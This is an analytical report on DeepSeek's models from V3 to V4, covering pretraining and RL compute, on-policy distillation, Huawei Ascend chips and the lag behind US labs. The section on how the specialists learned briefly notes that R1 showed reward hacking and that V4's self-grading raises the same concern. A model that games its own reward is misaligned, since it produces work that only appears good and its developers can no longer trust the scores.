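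Speciale also reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 international olympiads in mathematics (35 points out of 42) and informatics (492 out of 600). Those results took a lot of extra computation. For each informatics problem, DeepSeek generated 500 solutions, discarded those that failed simple checks, and submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning. In mathematics, the model revised each proof until it gave the proof full marks or reached a limit. DeepSeek (2025) offered Speciale only through its API, without tool use, and kept V3.2's answers shorter to limit cost and delay.

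V3.2's results on agent tasks were mixed. It beat GPT-5 by 46.4 to 35.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, but lost by 38.0 to 50.9 on MCP-Mark, a test of tool use. DeepSeek noticed that V3.2 often checked its work repeatedly until it reached its 128,000-token limit.

DeepSeek attributed V3.2's gains to the larger RL budget and said that performance had risen steadily with it. The explanation is plausible, but DeepSeek didn't publish a curve of performance against RL budget or train a version with a smaller one. V3.2 was also trained on better agent tasks than R1 and had nearly 1.8 trillion more tokens of continued pretraining.

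V3.2 was further behind in outside tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which V3.2 scored 144.6, GPT-5 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro 154.0. Even the top of V3.2's uncertainty range, 147.2, is below GPT-5's score. V3.2 was about level with o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from April 2025. It was still a real improvement on R1, which had scored 139.3.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) provides some indirect evidence. DeepSeek considered V3.2 similar to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on reasoning tests. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1 and behind the leading American models.

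Vals AI's *DeepSeek V3.2 (Thinking)* reports a much worse result, ranking the model 24th of 28 on the company's main index. That ranking deserves less weight because Vals AI limited the model's output to 20,480 tokens, half of what V3.2 used on average on Codeforces.

### What more RL did not supply

Geopolitechs' *What DeepSeek V3.2 Really Tells Us* reports that Gou Zhibin, a researcher at DeepSeek, thinks Gemini 3 showed the value of scaling up pretraining, while Speciale showed that scaling up RL with very long contexts could bring equally large gains. Geopolitechs infers that the base model doesn't fully determine how far post-training can go. This fits Speciale's results in mathematics and competitive programming, where it caught up with Gemini using a base first pretrained in 2024.

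*DeepSeek-V3.2* ends more cautiously. It acknowledges that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models, and attributes this to "fewer total training FLOPs". The model also needed more tokens than Gemini to produce answers of the same quality, and was still worse at complex tasks. DeepSeek planned to work on shorter reasoning and better post-training, but it planned to close the knowledge gap by using more compute for pretraining.

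## DeepSeek-V4: a larger base model, and specialists merged by distillation

DeepSeek returned to pretraining with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, which it released in preview on 24 April 2026. They were its first models with a new architecture since V3, as The Decoder noted in *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. The sizes and token counts below come from DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the compute figures are calculated with the usual formula.

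| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Pretraining FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Relative to V3 | 1 | 0.76 | 2.95 |

V4-Pro took about three times as much pretraining compute as V3, mostly because it trained on 2.2 times as many tokens. It has 2.4 times as many total parameters as V3, but only 1.3 times as many active ones. It still took only a quarter of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

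The formula leaves out attention, which matters more for V4 than it did for V3. DeepSeek kept V3's passages short until the end of pretraining. It apparently switched V4-Flash to passages of 64,000 tokens after about the first trillion tokens of training, and later to passages of a million. Passages of 64,000 tokens add about a fifth to the compute per token for Flash and a sixth for Pro, judging by the published settings. With V3's attention, they would have roughly tripled the compute per token.

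V4 saves this compute by merging earlier tokens before comparing them with the new one. In about half of its layers, it merges every four tokens into one entry, and V3.2's indexer then picks the most relevant entries, up to 1,024 in V4-Pro. Most of the other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and use all the entries. Both kinds of layer also use the last 128 tokens unmerged. In a text of a million tokens, the first kind picks 1,024 entries out of 250,000, and the second uses about 7,800. DeepSeek estimates that at this length, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as many FLOP as V3.2 to generate a token and 10 per cent as much memory to store earlier tokens.

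### What the extra pretraining improved

DeepSeek had planned to close V3.2's knowledge gap with more pretraining. Its tests of the three base models, before any post-training, indicate how well that worked.

| Test | V3.2 base | V4-Flash base | V4-Pro base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric (recall of facts) | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
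| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| MATH | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| BigCodeBench (coding) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |
| LongBench-V2 (long documents) | 40.2 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

V4-Pro nearly doubled V3.2's score on SimpleQA-Verified. Flash trained on almost as much text as Pro but scored only 2 points higher than V3.2, so most of Pro's gain probably came from its size. The gains in mathematics and coding were smaller, and V3.2's base still had the best score on BigCodeBench.

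Flash's base model beat V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's tests despite using less pretraining compute. DeepSeek credits better data, architecture and training methods, but its comparison doesn't separate their effects.

### What DeepSeek no longer disclosed

In its account of V4's pretraining and post-training, DeepSeek gives no GPU-hours, cost or post-training share, and doesn't name the chips. We can estimate the pretraining FLOP, but not how DeepSeek divided compute between the stages. Post-training rose from 0.2 per cent of pretraining compute for V3 to over 10 per cent for V3.2, but we can't tell whether it kept rising for V4.

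If V4 matched V3's FLOP per GPU-hour, pretraining would take 7.9 million H800-hours for V4-Pro and 2.0 million for V4-Flash. Together they would cost about $20 million at $2 per hour, and 10,000 H100-equivalents could do the work in 41 days. If post-training stayed at 10 per cent of pretraining compute, V4-Pro's would take about 790,000 GPU-hours, three times the minimum for V3.2.

These conversions are much less reliable than the figures for V3, partly because the chips may have been different and partly because training was less stable. V3's training had gone smoothly, but V4's prediction error sometimes jumped, and returning to an earlier saved state helped only for a while. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. To counter them, it used a slightly older copy of the parameters to choose each token's experts. This slows training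 by about 20 per cent while it is on, so the software switches it on only after a jump.

### How the specialists learned

DeepSeek again trained a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each started from the base model and went through SFT, then RL with GRPO. DeepSeek also trained specialists to reason at different lengths, by varying the penalty for long answers and the maximum length.

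For tasks that no program can check, V4's training uses no separate reward model. The model being trained grades its own answers against written criteria, and RL improves its grading along with its answers. This reduces the need for human examples and for a second model in the chips' memory. But self-grading is a worry after the reward hacking DeepSeek saw with R1. DeepSeek called the scoring highly robust but published no measurements to support this.

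### On-policy distillation

For V3.2, DeepSeek had merged its specialists by training one model on their stored answers and then running RL on all the tasks together. For V4, it replaced that final RL stage with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teachers score it:

1. The student answers a question.
2. A specialist reads the answer and, at each position, calculates its own probabilities for every possible next token.
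3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

The quantity that training minimises is a weighted sum over the teachers:

loss = Σᵢ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

KL(S ‖ T) = Σᵥ S(v) × log(S(v) ÷ T(v))

Here wᵢ is the weight of teacher i, and S(v) and T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to token v. This is the reverse KL divergence, which is large when the student assigns high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Training on stored answers minimises the forward version, KL(T ‖ S), which is large when the student assigns too little probability to tokens that the teacher might generate.

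Suppose tokens A and B are equally good ways to continue and C is a mistake, and a teacher model assigns them probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The table compares two possible students.

| Student's probabilities for A, B and C | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

Reverse KL favours the first student, which produces only one of the good continuations, while forward KL favours the second, which produces both but makes the mistake a third of the time. The first student's behaviour is usually better for a model that has to finish a long proof or program.

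Generating its own text during training also gives the student practice in recovering from its own errors. A student that learns only from its teacher's answers may never have been trained on the kind of text that follows a mistake it has made.

On-policy distillation takes more compute than training on stored answers. Training on stored text takes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, and the teacher has to generate the text only once. On-policy distillation takes 2 for the student to generate text, 2 for the teacher to process it and 6 to train the student, for a total of 10, the same as the estimate for GRPO. The student also has to keep generating new text as it changes during training.

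For a model of V4-Pro's size, training on a billion stored tokens would take about 240 GPU-hours at V3's pretraining speed, and creating them would take perhaps 1,700 more at the rate of R1's SFT data. On-policy distillation on a billion tokens would take about 4,700 GPU-hours at R1-Zero's speed. V4's more efficient attention should reduce the 1,700 and 4,700 figures. The teacher's probabilities provide far more information than GRPO's single score for a whole answer, so the student probably needs fewer answers than it would in RL. DeepSeek didn't publish a comparison.

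DeepSeek used more than ten teachers. It sorts the training examples by teacher so that each teacher's output layer loads only once per batch, which suggests that each answer goes to one teacher. If every teacher processed every answer, the total would rise from 10 FLOP to at least 28.

Storing the teachers' probabilities would take a lot of memory because V4's vocabulary has 129,280 tokens, according to SemiAnalysis. For each token of text, DeepSeek instead stores the 7,168 numbers from which a teacher's output layer calculates the probabilities, and repeats that calculation during training. At two bytes per number, this reduces the storage for a million tokens of text from 259 gigabytes to 14. Another method uses fewer resources by comparing only the probabilities of the token the student wrote, but DeepSeek found that it gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable.

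DeepSeek's cluster can interrupt any job to make room for a more urgent one, which complicates both RL and distillation. Restarting unfinished answers from the beginning would teach the model to write short ones, because short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption. DeepSeek therefore saves every token as the model writes it and resumes from the last one saved.

DeepSeek wrote that on-policy distillation avoids the loss of skill that often comes with mixed RL. A few months earlier, in the V3.2 paper, it had recommended mixed RL as a way to prevent such losses. It presumably changed its mind after comparing the two, but it published no comparison. Nearly all the learning by trial and error now has to happen in the specialists, because the student is only trained to match them.

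### How far V4 trailed the leaders

DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed the best models by about 3 to 6 months in reasoning. DeepSeek reported the scores below, with both V4 models reasoning at maximum length.

| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 (mathematics) | 94.8 | 95.2 | 96.2 | 97.7 | 94.7 |
| Apex (harder mathematics) | 33.0 | 38.3 | 34.5 | 54.1 | 60.9 |
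| Codeforces rating | 3052 | 3206 | – | 3168 | 3052 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 34.1 | 57.9 | 46.2 | 45.3 | 75.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 88.1 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 34.8 | 37.7 | 40.0 | 39.8 | 44.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 56.9 | 67.9 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 |

V4-Pro still scored almost 18 points below Gemini on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, but it beat Claude and GPT-5.4 by over 11 points. It trailed all three on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which test both knowledge and reasoning.

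The two V4 models went through the same kind of post-training on base models of very different sizes. Pro had almost four times Flash's pretraining compute. It scored 24 points higher on SimpleQA-Verified and 11 higher on Terminal-Bench, but only 5 higher on Apex and 0.4 higher on HMMT, where both were close to the maximum. As with R1, long reasoning helped far more in mathematics than in factual recall.

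CAISI tested V4-Pro independently and put it about 8 months behind, at roughly the level of GPT-5. It ran the model on Nvidia chips in the cloud and chose its tests before seeing any results. To combine them, it treated models as students and tasks as exam questions:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is a model's ability and δ is a task's difficulty. CAISI converted ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 1260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were therefore about 12 times V4-Pro's.

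The gap depended heavily on the kind of test. In three mathematics competitions, V4-Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent and was never more than 3 points behind GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which are also private, it scored 46 per cent against 79.

CAISI noted that V4-Pro looked about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old, on the tests DeepSeek had chosen. As a US government agency, CAISI isn't a neutral judge of a Chinese model, but its result fits the lag of 8 to 10 months that *How far behind are open models* found on private questions. DeepSeek's estimate of 3 to 6 months was for reasoning, whereas CAISI's 8 months was an average over five fields, including cybersecurity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in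 the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* describes DeepSeek's estimate as broadly consistent with a US lead of about seven months, and suggests the gap may be widening.

### Huawei chips, stage by stage

DeepSeek's models moved to Huawei's Ascend chips first for inference (running a finished model for users). According to 东方财富网's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), the first large deployment came around the Chinese New Year of 2025, just after R1's release.

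Inference is the easiest stage to move. One copy of the model runs on a limited group of chips, and a fault affects only the users of that copy. Pretraining needs thousands of chips to work in step for weeks, so one failure can stop them all. RL and on-policy distillation are in between, because much of their work is generating and reading text, which resembles inference. A laboratory could in principle generate and read text on Huawei chips and update the model on Nvidia's. But the two kinds of chip would round numbers differently, which would worsen the mismatch between generation and training that DeepSeek worked to remove in V3.2.

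A broker's note reported in 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) argued that moving inference also frees Nvidia chips for training. This could matter a lot, since in early 2025 DeepSeek at times used more H800s to serve customers than it had used to train V3.

The best evidence for post-training on Huawei chips comes from outside DeepSeek. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports a Shenzhen government announcement that a Huawei-led team post-trained V4-Pro in June 2026 on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, updating all 1.6 trillion parameters. By arithmetic speed, those chips equal about 760 H100s, more than the 512 H800s DeepSeek used for R1. The announcement, which comes from the government of Huawei's home city, is evidence that Ascends can do this kind of training, but not that they do it efficiently. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek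 model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) says Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in inference but were still struggling with training.

DeepSeek had tested V4's software for moving tokens between experts on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. On 30 September 2026, it released Ascend versions of much of its low-level software. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe this as a trade, because Huawei needs a leading laboratory to prove its chips and DeepSeek needs compute it can't buy. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or possibly 2027. They also report that only a fraction of Huawei's chips and memory meet the intended specification, so Huawei sells the rest in weaker versions.

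By December, Ascend 950s were handling a substantial part of the traffic for V4.1-Flash, the September model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, and that the first token of the answer typically arrived after 277 milliseconds, with the rest following at 138 tokens per second. It also gives a full-load rate of 26,030 new input tokens per second for each chip, or 929,600 when counting the 97.2 per cent of input that DeepSeek had already processed and saved.

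With 8 billion parameters active for input, 26,030 tokens per second is about 416 trillion FLOP per second. By the same formula, V3's H800s averaged 343 trillion in pretraining. The comparison somewhat favours Huawei, because inference can use less precise numbers and has no backward pass. The Ascend does worse against a newer chip. 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) puts its throughput at 33 per cent of an unnamed competitor's for reading input and 42 per cent for writing output.

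### The plan to train V5 on Ascend chips

DeepSeek reportedly plans to move pretraining to Huawei chips next, with the Ascend 950 as the core training hardware for V5 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the news to a 3 November report in STAR Market Daily, which cited several industry sources. The plan is plausible given DeepSeek's work on Ascend software and the 160,000-chip cluster it reportedly wants to build, but it could change if training on the new chips proves unreliable.

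If DeepSeek gets that cluster and uses it for V5, it could train a much larger model. Based on Cunningham's estimate of the chips' training performance, 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would train about as fast as 40,000 to 50,000 H100s. They could repeat V4-Pro's pretraining in about a week. A three-month run would use about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, near the bottom of the range estimated for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

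## How much of the compute gap the choice of stages closed

Between V3 and V3.2, DeepSeek raised post-training from 0.2 per cent of the pretraining hours to over 10 per cent. In the same year, its models went from rivalling GPT-4o to rivalling GPT-5 on many tests. It is unclear how much the new allocation contributed, because DeepSeek also improved its data and model design that year, and every other laboratory was improving too.

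### The cases side by side

The scores below come from Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI refits it as new results arrive, so these figures from September 2026 differ slightly from the older ones in the section on V3.2.

| Model | Pretraining FLOP (calculated) | Post-training, relative to pretraining hours | Index score | Points behind the leader | Lag in months (estimated) |
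|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3, December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.2%, disclosed | 133.1 | 9.6 | 6.2 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| R1, January 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.5%, from disclosed hours | 139.7 | 3.0 | 4.3 (o1-mini) |
| V3.2, December 2025 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | over 10%, disclosed | 146.5 | 6.6 | 7.5 (o3) |
| V4-Pro preview, April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | undisclosed | 149.2 | 12.5 | 8.5 (GPT-5) |
| V4-Flash official, July 2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | undisclosed | 154.4 | 8.1 | 7.6 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
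| V4-Pro official, August 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴, if the base is unchanged | undisclosed | 155.2 | 7.3 | 8.0 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |

We calculated the FLOP figures from the model sizes and token counts that DeepSeek published. For the lags, we used Epoch AI's method for comparing China and the United States. It counts the time since the release of the newest leading US model that a given model beat or came within one point of. The last column shows that US model in brackets.

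R1 came closest to the frontier, in both points and months. If we count instead from o1, the first US model to outscore R1, the lag was only a month. The scores are uncertain by a few points, but Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for V3, 128.6 to 135.6, lies entirely below R1's, which starts at 137.3.

### What R1's hours would have bought in pretraining

Everything in R1's cost table came to 147,000 GPU-hours. At V3's pretraining rate, DeepSeek could instead have trained V3 on another 0.82 trillion tokens, 5.5 per cent more than it did. A published scaling law gives an idea of what this would have achieved. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the results of over 400 training runs:

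L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

L is the prediction loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Only the last term depends on D. With V3's 37 billion active parameters, the extra text lowers the loss from 1.8780 to 1.8768, a fall of 0.07 per cent. The formula describes dense models trained on different text, so its loss values are a poor guide to V3's actual loss, but the change would still be tiny if this estimate of it were several times too low. DeepSeek's small test of two ways to balance the experts produced a difference in loss four times as large.

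Loss doesn't convert directly into test scores, but Meta's three Llama 3.1 models allow a rough conversion because they were trained on about the same amount of text and differ mainly in size. They scored 115.4, 125.5 and 129.0 on Epoch AI's index. That is about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute between the two smaller models and 4.6 between the two larger ones. At those rates, 5.5 per cent more pretraining would have added 0.1 to 0.25 points to V3's score.

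R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 was 79.8 per cent, compared with V3's 39.2. DeepSeek would have needed 4 to 28 times V3's compute to gain those 6.6 points from pretraining alone. Even four times would have meant 8 million more GPU-hours, over 50 times what R1 took.

So RL was a far better use of the next 147,000 GPU hours than more pretraining, but that doesn't make it more valuable in general. DeepSeek had already used 2.66 million hours on pretraining and almost none on RL, and it found in trials with small models that RL achieves little on a weak base model.

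AIME is also the comparison that favours RL most. R1 beat V3 by 12 points on GPQA and by only 5 on SimpleQA. R1 writes much longer answers, so some of its advantage comes from the extra compute it uses on each answer, which training hours don't include.

Using V3 as the baseline understates the benefit of RL in one respect. V3 had learned from an early R1-series model, so its score of 39.2 on AIME already includes some of that benefit. V3's base model scored about 16.

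### What else closed the gap

V3 had already caught up considerably before RL contributed much. It used an estimated 4 to 9 times less compute than the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet (see the section on chip stocks) and scored 3.1 points higher on the index. On the Llama scale, that lead is equivalent to another factor of 2 to 5 in compute. V3's total compute advantage was therefore between 8-fold and 43-fold, while the gain from R1's RL was equivalent to a 4-fold to 28-fold increase in compute.

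These ranges overlap too much to rank the two, but they make it hard to argue that DeepSeek caught up mainly by moving compute between stages.

General progress is the easiest of the other causes to estimate. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. His team's 2020 estimate was 1.68-fold a year, but it covered only better algorithms, not hardware. By his dates, DeepSeek trained V3 about 7 to 10 months after Anthropic trained Sonnet. At fourfold a year, the cost would have fallen by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time. That leaves a factor of 1.3 to 4 of the compute saving attributable to DeepSeek's own choices.

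Amodei went further and argued that V3 showed no efficiency gain beyond the normal trend. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet and GPT-4o by about a factor of two in compute. Allowing for ordinary progress as well, he estimated that a cost eight times lower would have been "totally normal". Epoch AI's scores don't support the factor of two, since they put V3 ahead of both models, but Amodei was thinking partly of real-world coding, where he said Sonnet remained much better. He also runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was making a case for export controls. But RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) treats such efficiency gains as normal in the field too, including at the leading American companies.

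V3's mixture of experts probably accounts for much of what remains. In a small controlled test, DeepSeek found that the design gave a 2.5-fold saving in compute, which is near the middle of the range from 1.3 to 4. Some of that saving is general progress too, because other laboratories were adopting the design.

Entering late helped DeepSeek in two ways. First, the frontier moved slowly before reasoning models arrived, by about 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, which made it easier for a follower to catch up in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 3.8 points more than the first GPT-4, which was 15 months older. Second, OpenAI's release of o1-preview in September 2024 showed that RL on reasoning worked, though DeepSeek still had to find its own method because OpenAI hid the model's reasoning.

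DeepSeek could read how Meta had trained Llama, but it also published its own methods for training V3, which any rival could then use. A published efficiency gain helps a follower catch up only until the leader adopts it. Teacher models from outside DeepSeek probably contributed little to R1's mathematics and possibly more to its writing.

People disagree about whether the chip shortage made DeepSeek efficient. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests that the controls may be speeding up China's progress, because engineers there are finding ways to do more with limited compute. Amodei thought DeepSeek's innovations came more from its engineers' great talent than from the controls.

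V3 offers some support to both. DeepSeek clearly designed parts of it around the H800's slow links, such as the rule that each token goes to at most four servers. But that work mostly made up for the slow links, since V3's chips ended up about as fast as Meta's H100s. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek dropped the limit on servers for V4 and redesigned how it spread the model over its chips. This suggests that the limit was a workaround rather than a better design.

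### A toy model of allocation

A small invented model helps to separate the effect of allocation from that of chips. Suppose a laboratory's effective compute is

E = P^0.7 × R^0.3

where P is its pretraining compute and R its RL compute. The exponents are made up for illustration.

In a hypothetical case, the leader has 1,000 units of compute and the follower has 100, a raw ratio of 10. The leader puts 1 per cent into RL, so P = 990, R = 10 and its effective compute is 249. The follower puts in 5 per cent, so P = 95, R = 5 and its effective compute is 39. The effective ratio is therefore 6.4.

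| Leader's RL share | Follower's RL share | Effective ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10 |
| 1% | 5% | 6.4 |
| 1% | 30% | 4.6 |
| 30% | 5% | 13.8 |
| 30% | 10% | 11.7 |
| 30% | 30% | 10 |

If the leader moves to 30 per cent and the follower stays at 5, the effective ratio more than doubles, from 6.4 to 13.8. It is then higher than the raw ratio, even though the follower has the same chips and split as before.

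This happens because effective compute in the model is total compute multiplied by a factor that depends only on the split. If s is the share that goes to RL, the factor is

(1 − s)^0.7 × s^0.3

The factor is 0.25 at 1 per cent, 0.39 at 5 per cent, and peaks at 0.54 at 30 per cent. The effective ratio is the raw ratio times the leader's factor divided by the follower's, so it is smaller than the raw ratio only while the leader has the lower factor. Once the leader reaches the best split, the follower can at most match the leader's factor, and the effective ratio is at least the raw ratio of 10.

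A leader can also correct a poor split quickly because it needs no new chips, while a follower short of chips has to buy them. Even if the leader never changes its split, the follower can't get the ratio below 4.6 through allocation alone with these exponents.

The model assumes that extra RL always helps at the same rate, but in practice suitable tasks may run out or performance may approach a ceiling. It also leaves out that the best split of compute probably changes as methods improve.

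### Amodei's crossover point

Amodei made a similar argument about a week after R1 came out. He started from scaling, the steady improvement that comes with more training compute. In his invented example, a $1 million model solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent.

New ideas then shift this curve, so that the same result costs less. A discovery that doubles efficiency would let a company reach 40 per cent for $5 million. He wrote that frontier companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold, and very occasionally tenfold. They spend the savings on training smarter models, because those models are worth so much.

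Companies also occasionally start scaling something new. Until 2023 they had mainly scaled pretraining, and in 2024 they added RL on chains of thought. In his view, RL scaling was at such an early stage that all companies were still spending little on it, so any laboratory with a strong base model could get a large improvement by spending slightly more.

He called this a "crossover point", at which several companies could temporarily produce good reasoning models. He expected it to end quickly as companies raised their RL spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. He also expected the gap in chips to widen with the next generation of clusters.

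In the toy model's terms, Amodei thought the leaders' RL share was far too low in January 2025 and that they were about to raise it.

### How much the leaders scaled up

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said it had increased the compute for RL training about tenfold. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scored 147.1, compared with 142.7 for o1. In July 2025, xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with RL at the scale of pretraining, using its cluster of 200,000 chips.

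Epoch AI puts the training compute of Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that of Grok 4 at 5.0 × 10²⁶, though it labels the Grok 4 figure speculative. If RL accounts for the whole difference, the extra RL took as much compute as 45 pretraining runs of V3. Grok 4 scored 7.8 points higher than Grok 3 on the index. R1's RL took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, a ten-thousandth as much, for a gain of 6.6 points. The comparison is loose because Grok started from a higher score, but it fits Amodei's claim that RL was unusually cheap in January 2025.

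Research on RL scaling also supports him. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how accuracy rises during RL. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about the same as R1-Zero's. They found that the gains follow an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

C is the RL compute, M is the amount at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. Some training recipes had higher ceilings than others, but many details of a recipe changed only how fast the model approached its ceiling.

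Suppose a model starts at 15 per cent on some test, has a ceiling of 80 per cent, and makes half its possible gain in 10,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. It reaches 47.5 per cent after 10,000 hours, 74.1 after 100,000 and 79.4 after a million. The first tenfold increase in compute adds about 27 points, and the second adds about 5.

If scores level off like this as RL compute grows, that could explain why R1 matched o1 in mathematics even if OpenAI had used far more RL. Near the ceiling, a lab with ten times the RL compute scores only slightly higher. To benefit more from the extra compute, it has to use it on harder tasks or a better base model, which barely raises its score on the same test.

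### Whether the crossover ended

R1 was 3.0 points behind the leader when it came out. Its update, R1-0528, was 5.1 points behind in late May 2025, and V3.2 was 6.6 points behind in December.

DeepSeek's progress slowed after R1. R1 gained 6.6 points over V3 in less than a month. The next 6.8 points, from R1 to V3.2, took over ten months, although DeepSeek had nearly doubled its post-training budget and trained the model on almost 1.8 trillion more tokens. That is about 8 points a year, compared with 14 points a year for the US frontier since the first reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, the US rate is more than twice what it was before those models.

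We would expect this if the move to RL gave DeepSeek a single large gain that its rivals then also made. With V4, which had a new base model, DeepSeek's rate of improvement moved closer to the frontier's again. It gained about 12 points a year from V3.2 to the official V4-Pro.

Amodei was therefore right that the near-tie would be short, but less right to suggest that few companies would be able to follow. By June 2026, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had all released models that scored higher than GPT-5. All three companies are still behind the leading models but continue to compete.

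The lag has not kept growing. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and late 2025, Chinese models trailed US ones by 4 to 14 months, and by 7 on average. The 14-month lag was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4, and the 4-month lag is consistent with R1. DeepSeek's lag of about 8 months in 2026 is close to the average. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, had a shorter lag. It scored 157.3, ahead of a US leader from a little over five months earlier.

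Other estimates for 2026 vary more, partly because they measure different things. CAISI estimated in April that V4-Pro was about 8 months behind, while DeepSeek's own estimate was 3 to 6 months for reasoning. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be as long as 9 months, and cited export controls, immature chip software and a crackdown on distillation.

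At the low end, Epoch AI reports that open-weight models from any country have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January 2026. Those two figures don't quite match, because at 14 points a year, 8 points amounts to nearly seven months. The lag in months depends heavily on what counts as a match, so the gap in points is probably the safer guide.

### The case that chip ratios mislead

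Chinese laboratories have now come close to the frontier several times with far fewer chips. Anyone judging them by chips alone would have expected much weaker models.

Recent measures make the performance gap look small. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a 2.7 per cent gap between the best American and Chinese models. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. China Daily is state-run, but its figure is close to Stanford's.

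Users' preferences support the same conclusion. On Arena, where people compare models' answers, Kimi K3 ranked ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for front-end coding, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). It tied with Sol in the general text ranking, and Moonshot charges much less for it.

V3.2 scored 146.5 on Epoch AI's index, close to Grok 4's 146.9. It came out less than five months after Grok 4 and, by Epoch AI's estimates, took about 130 times less compute. But GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a seventh of Grok 4's total. Part of the 130-fold difference therefore reflects how xAI used its compute rather than anything special about DeepSeek.

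Large chip ratios go with modest gaps in ability because scores rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each fixed gain in points requires multiplying compute. If half of OpenAI's compute in 2026 goes to serving users, the rest is still 50 to 95 times DeepSeek's whole stock. On the Llama scale, that ratio should produce a gap of 8 to 21 points if each company puts the same share into its best model. In August, the official V4-Pro was 6.5 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI's highest scorer.

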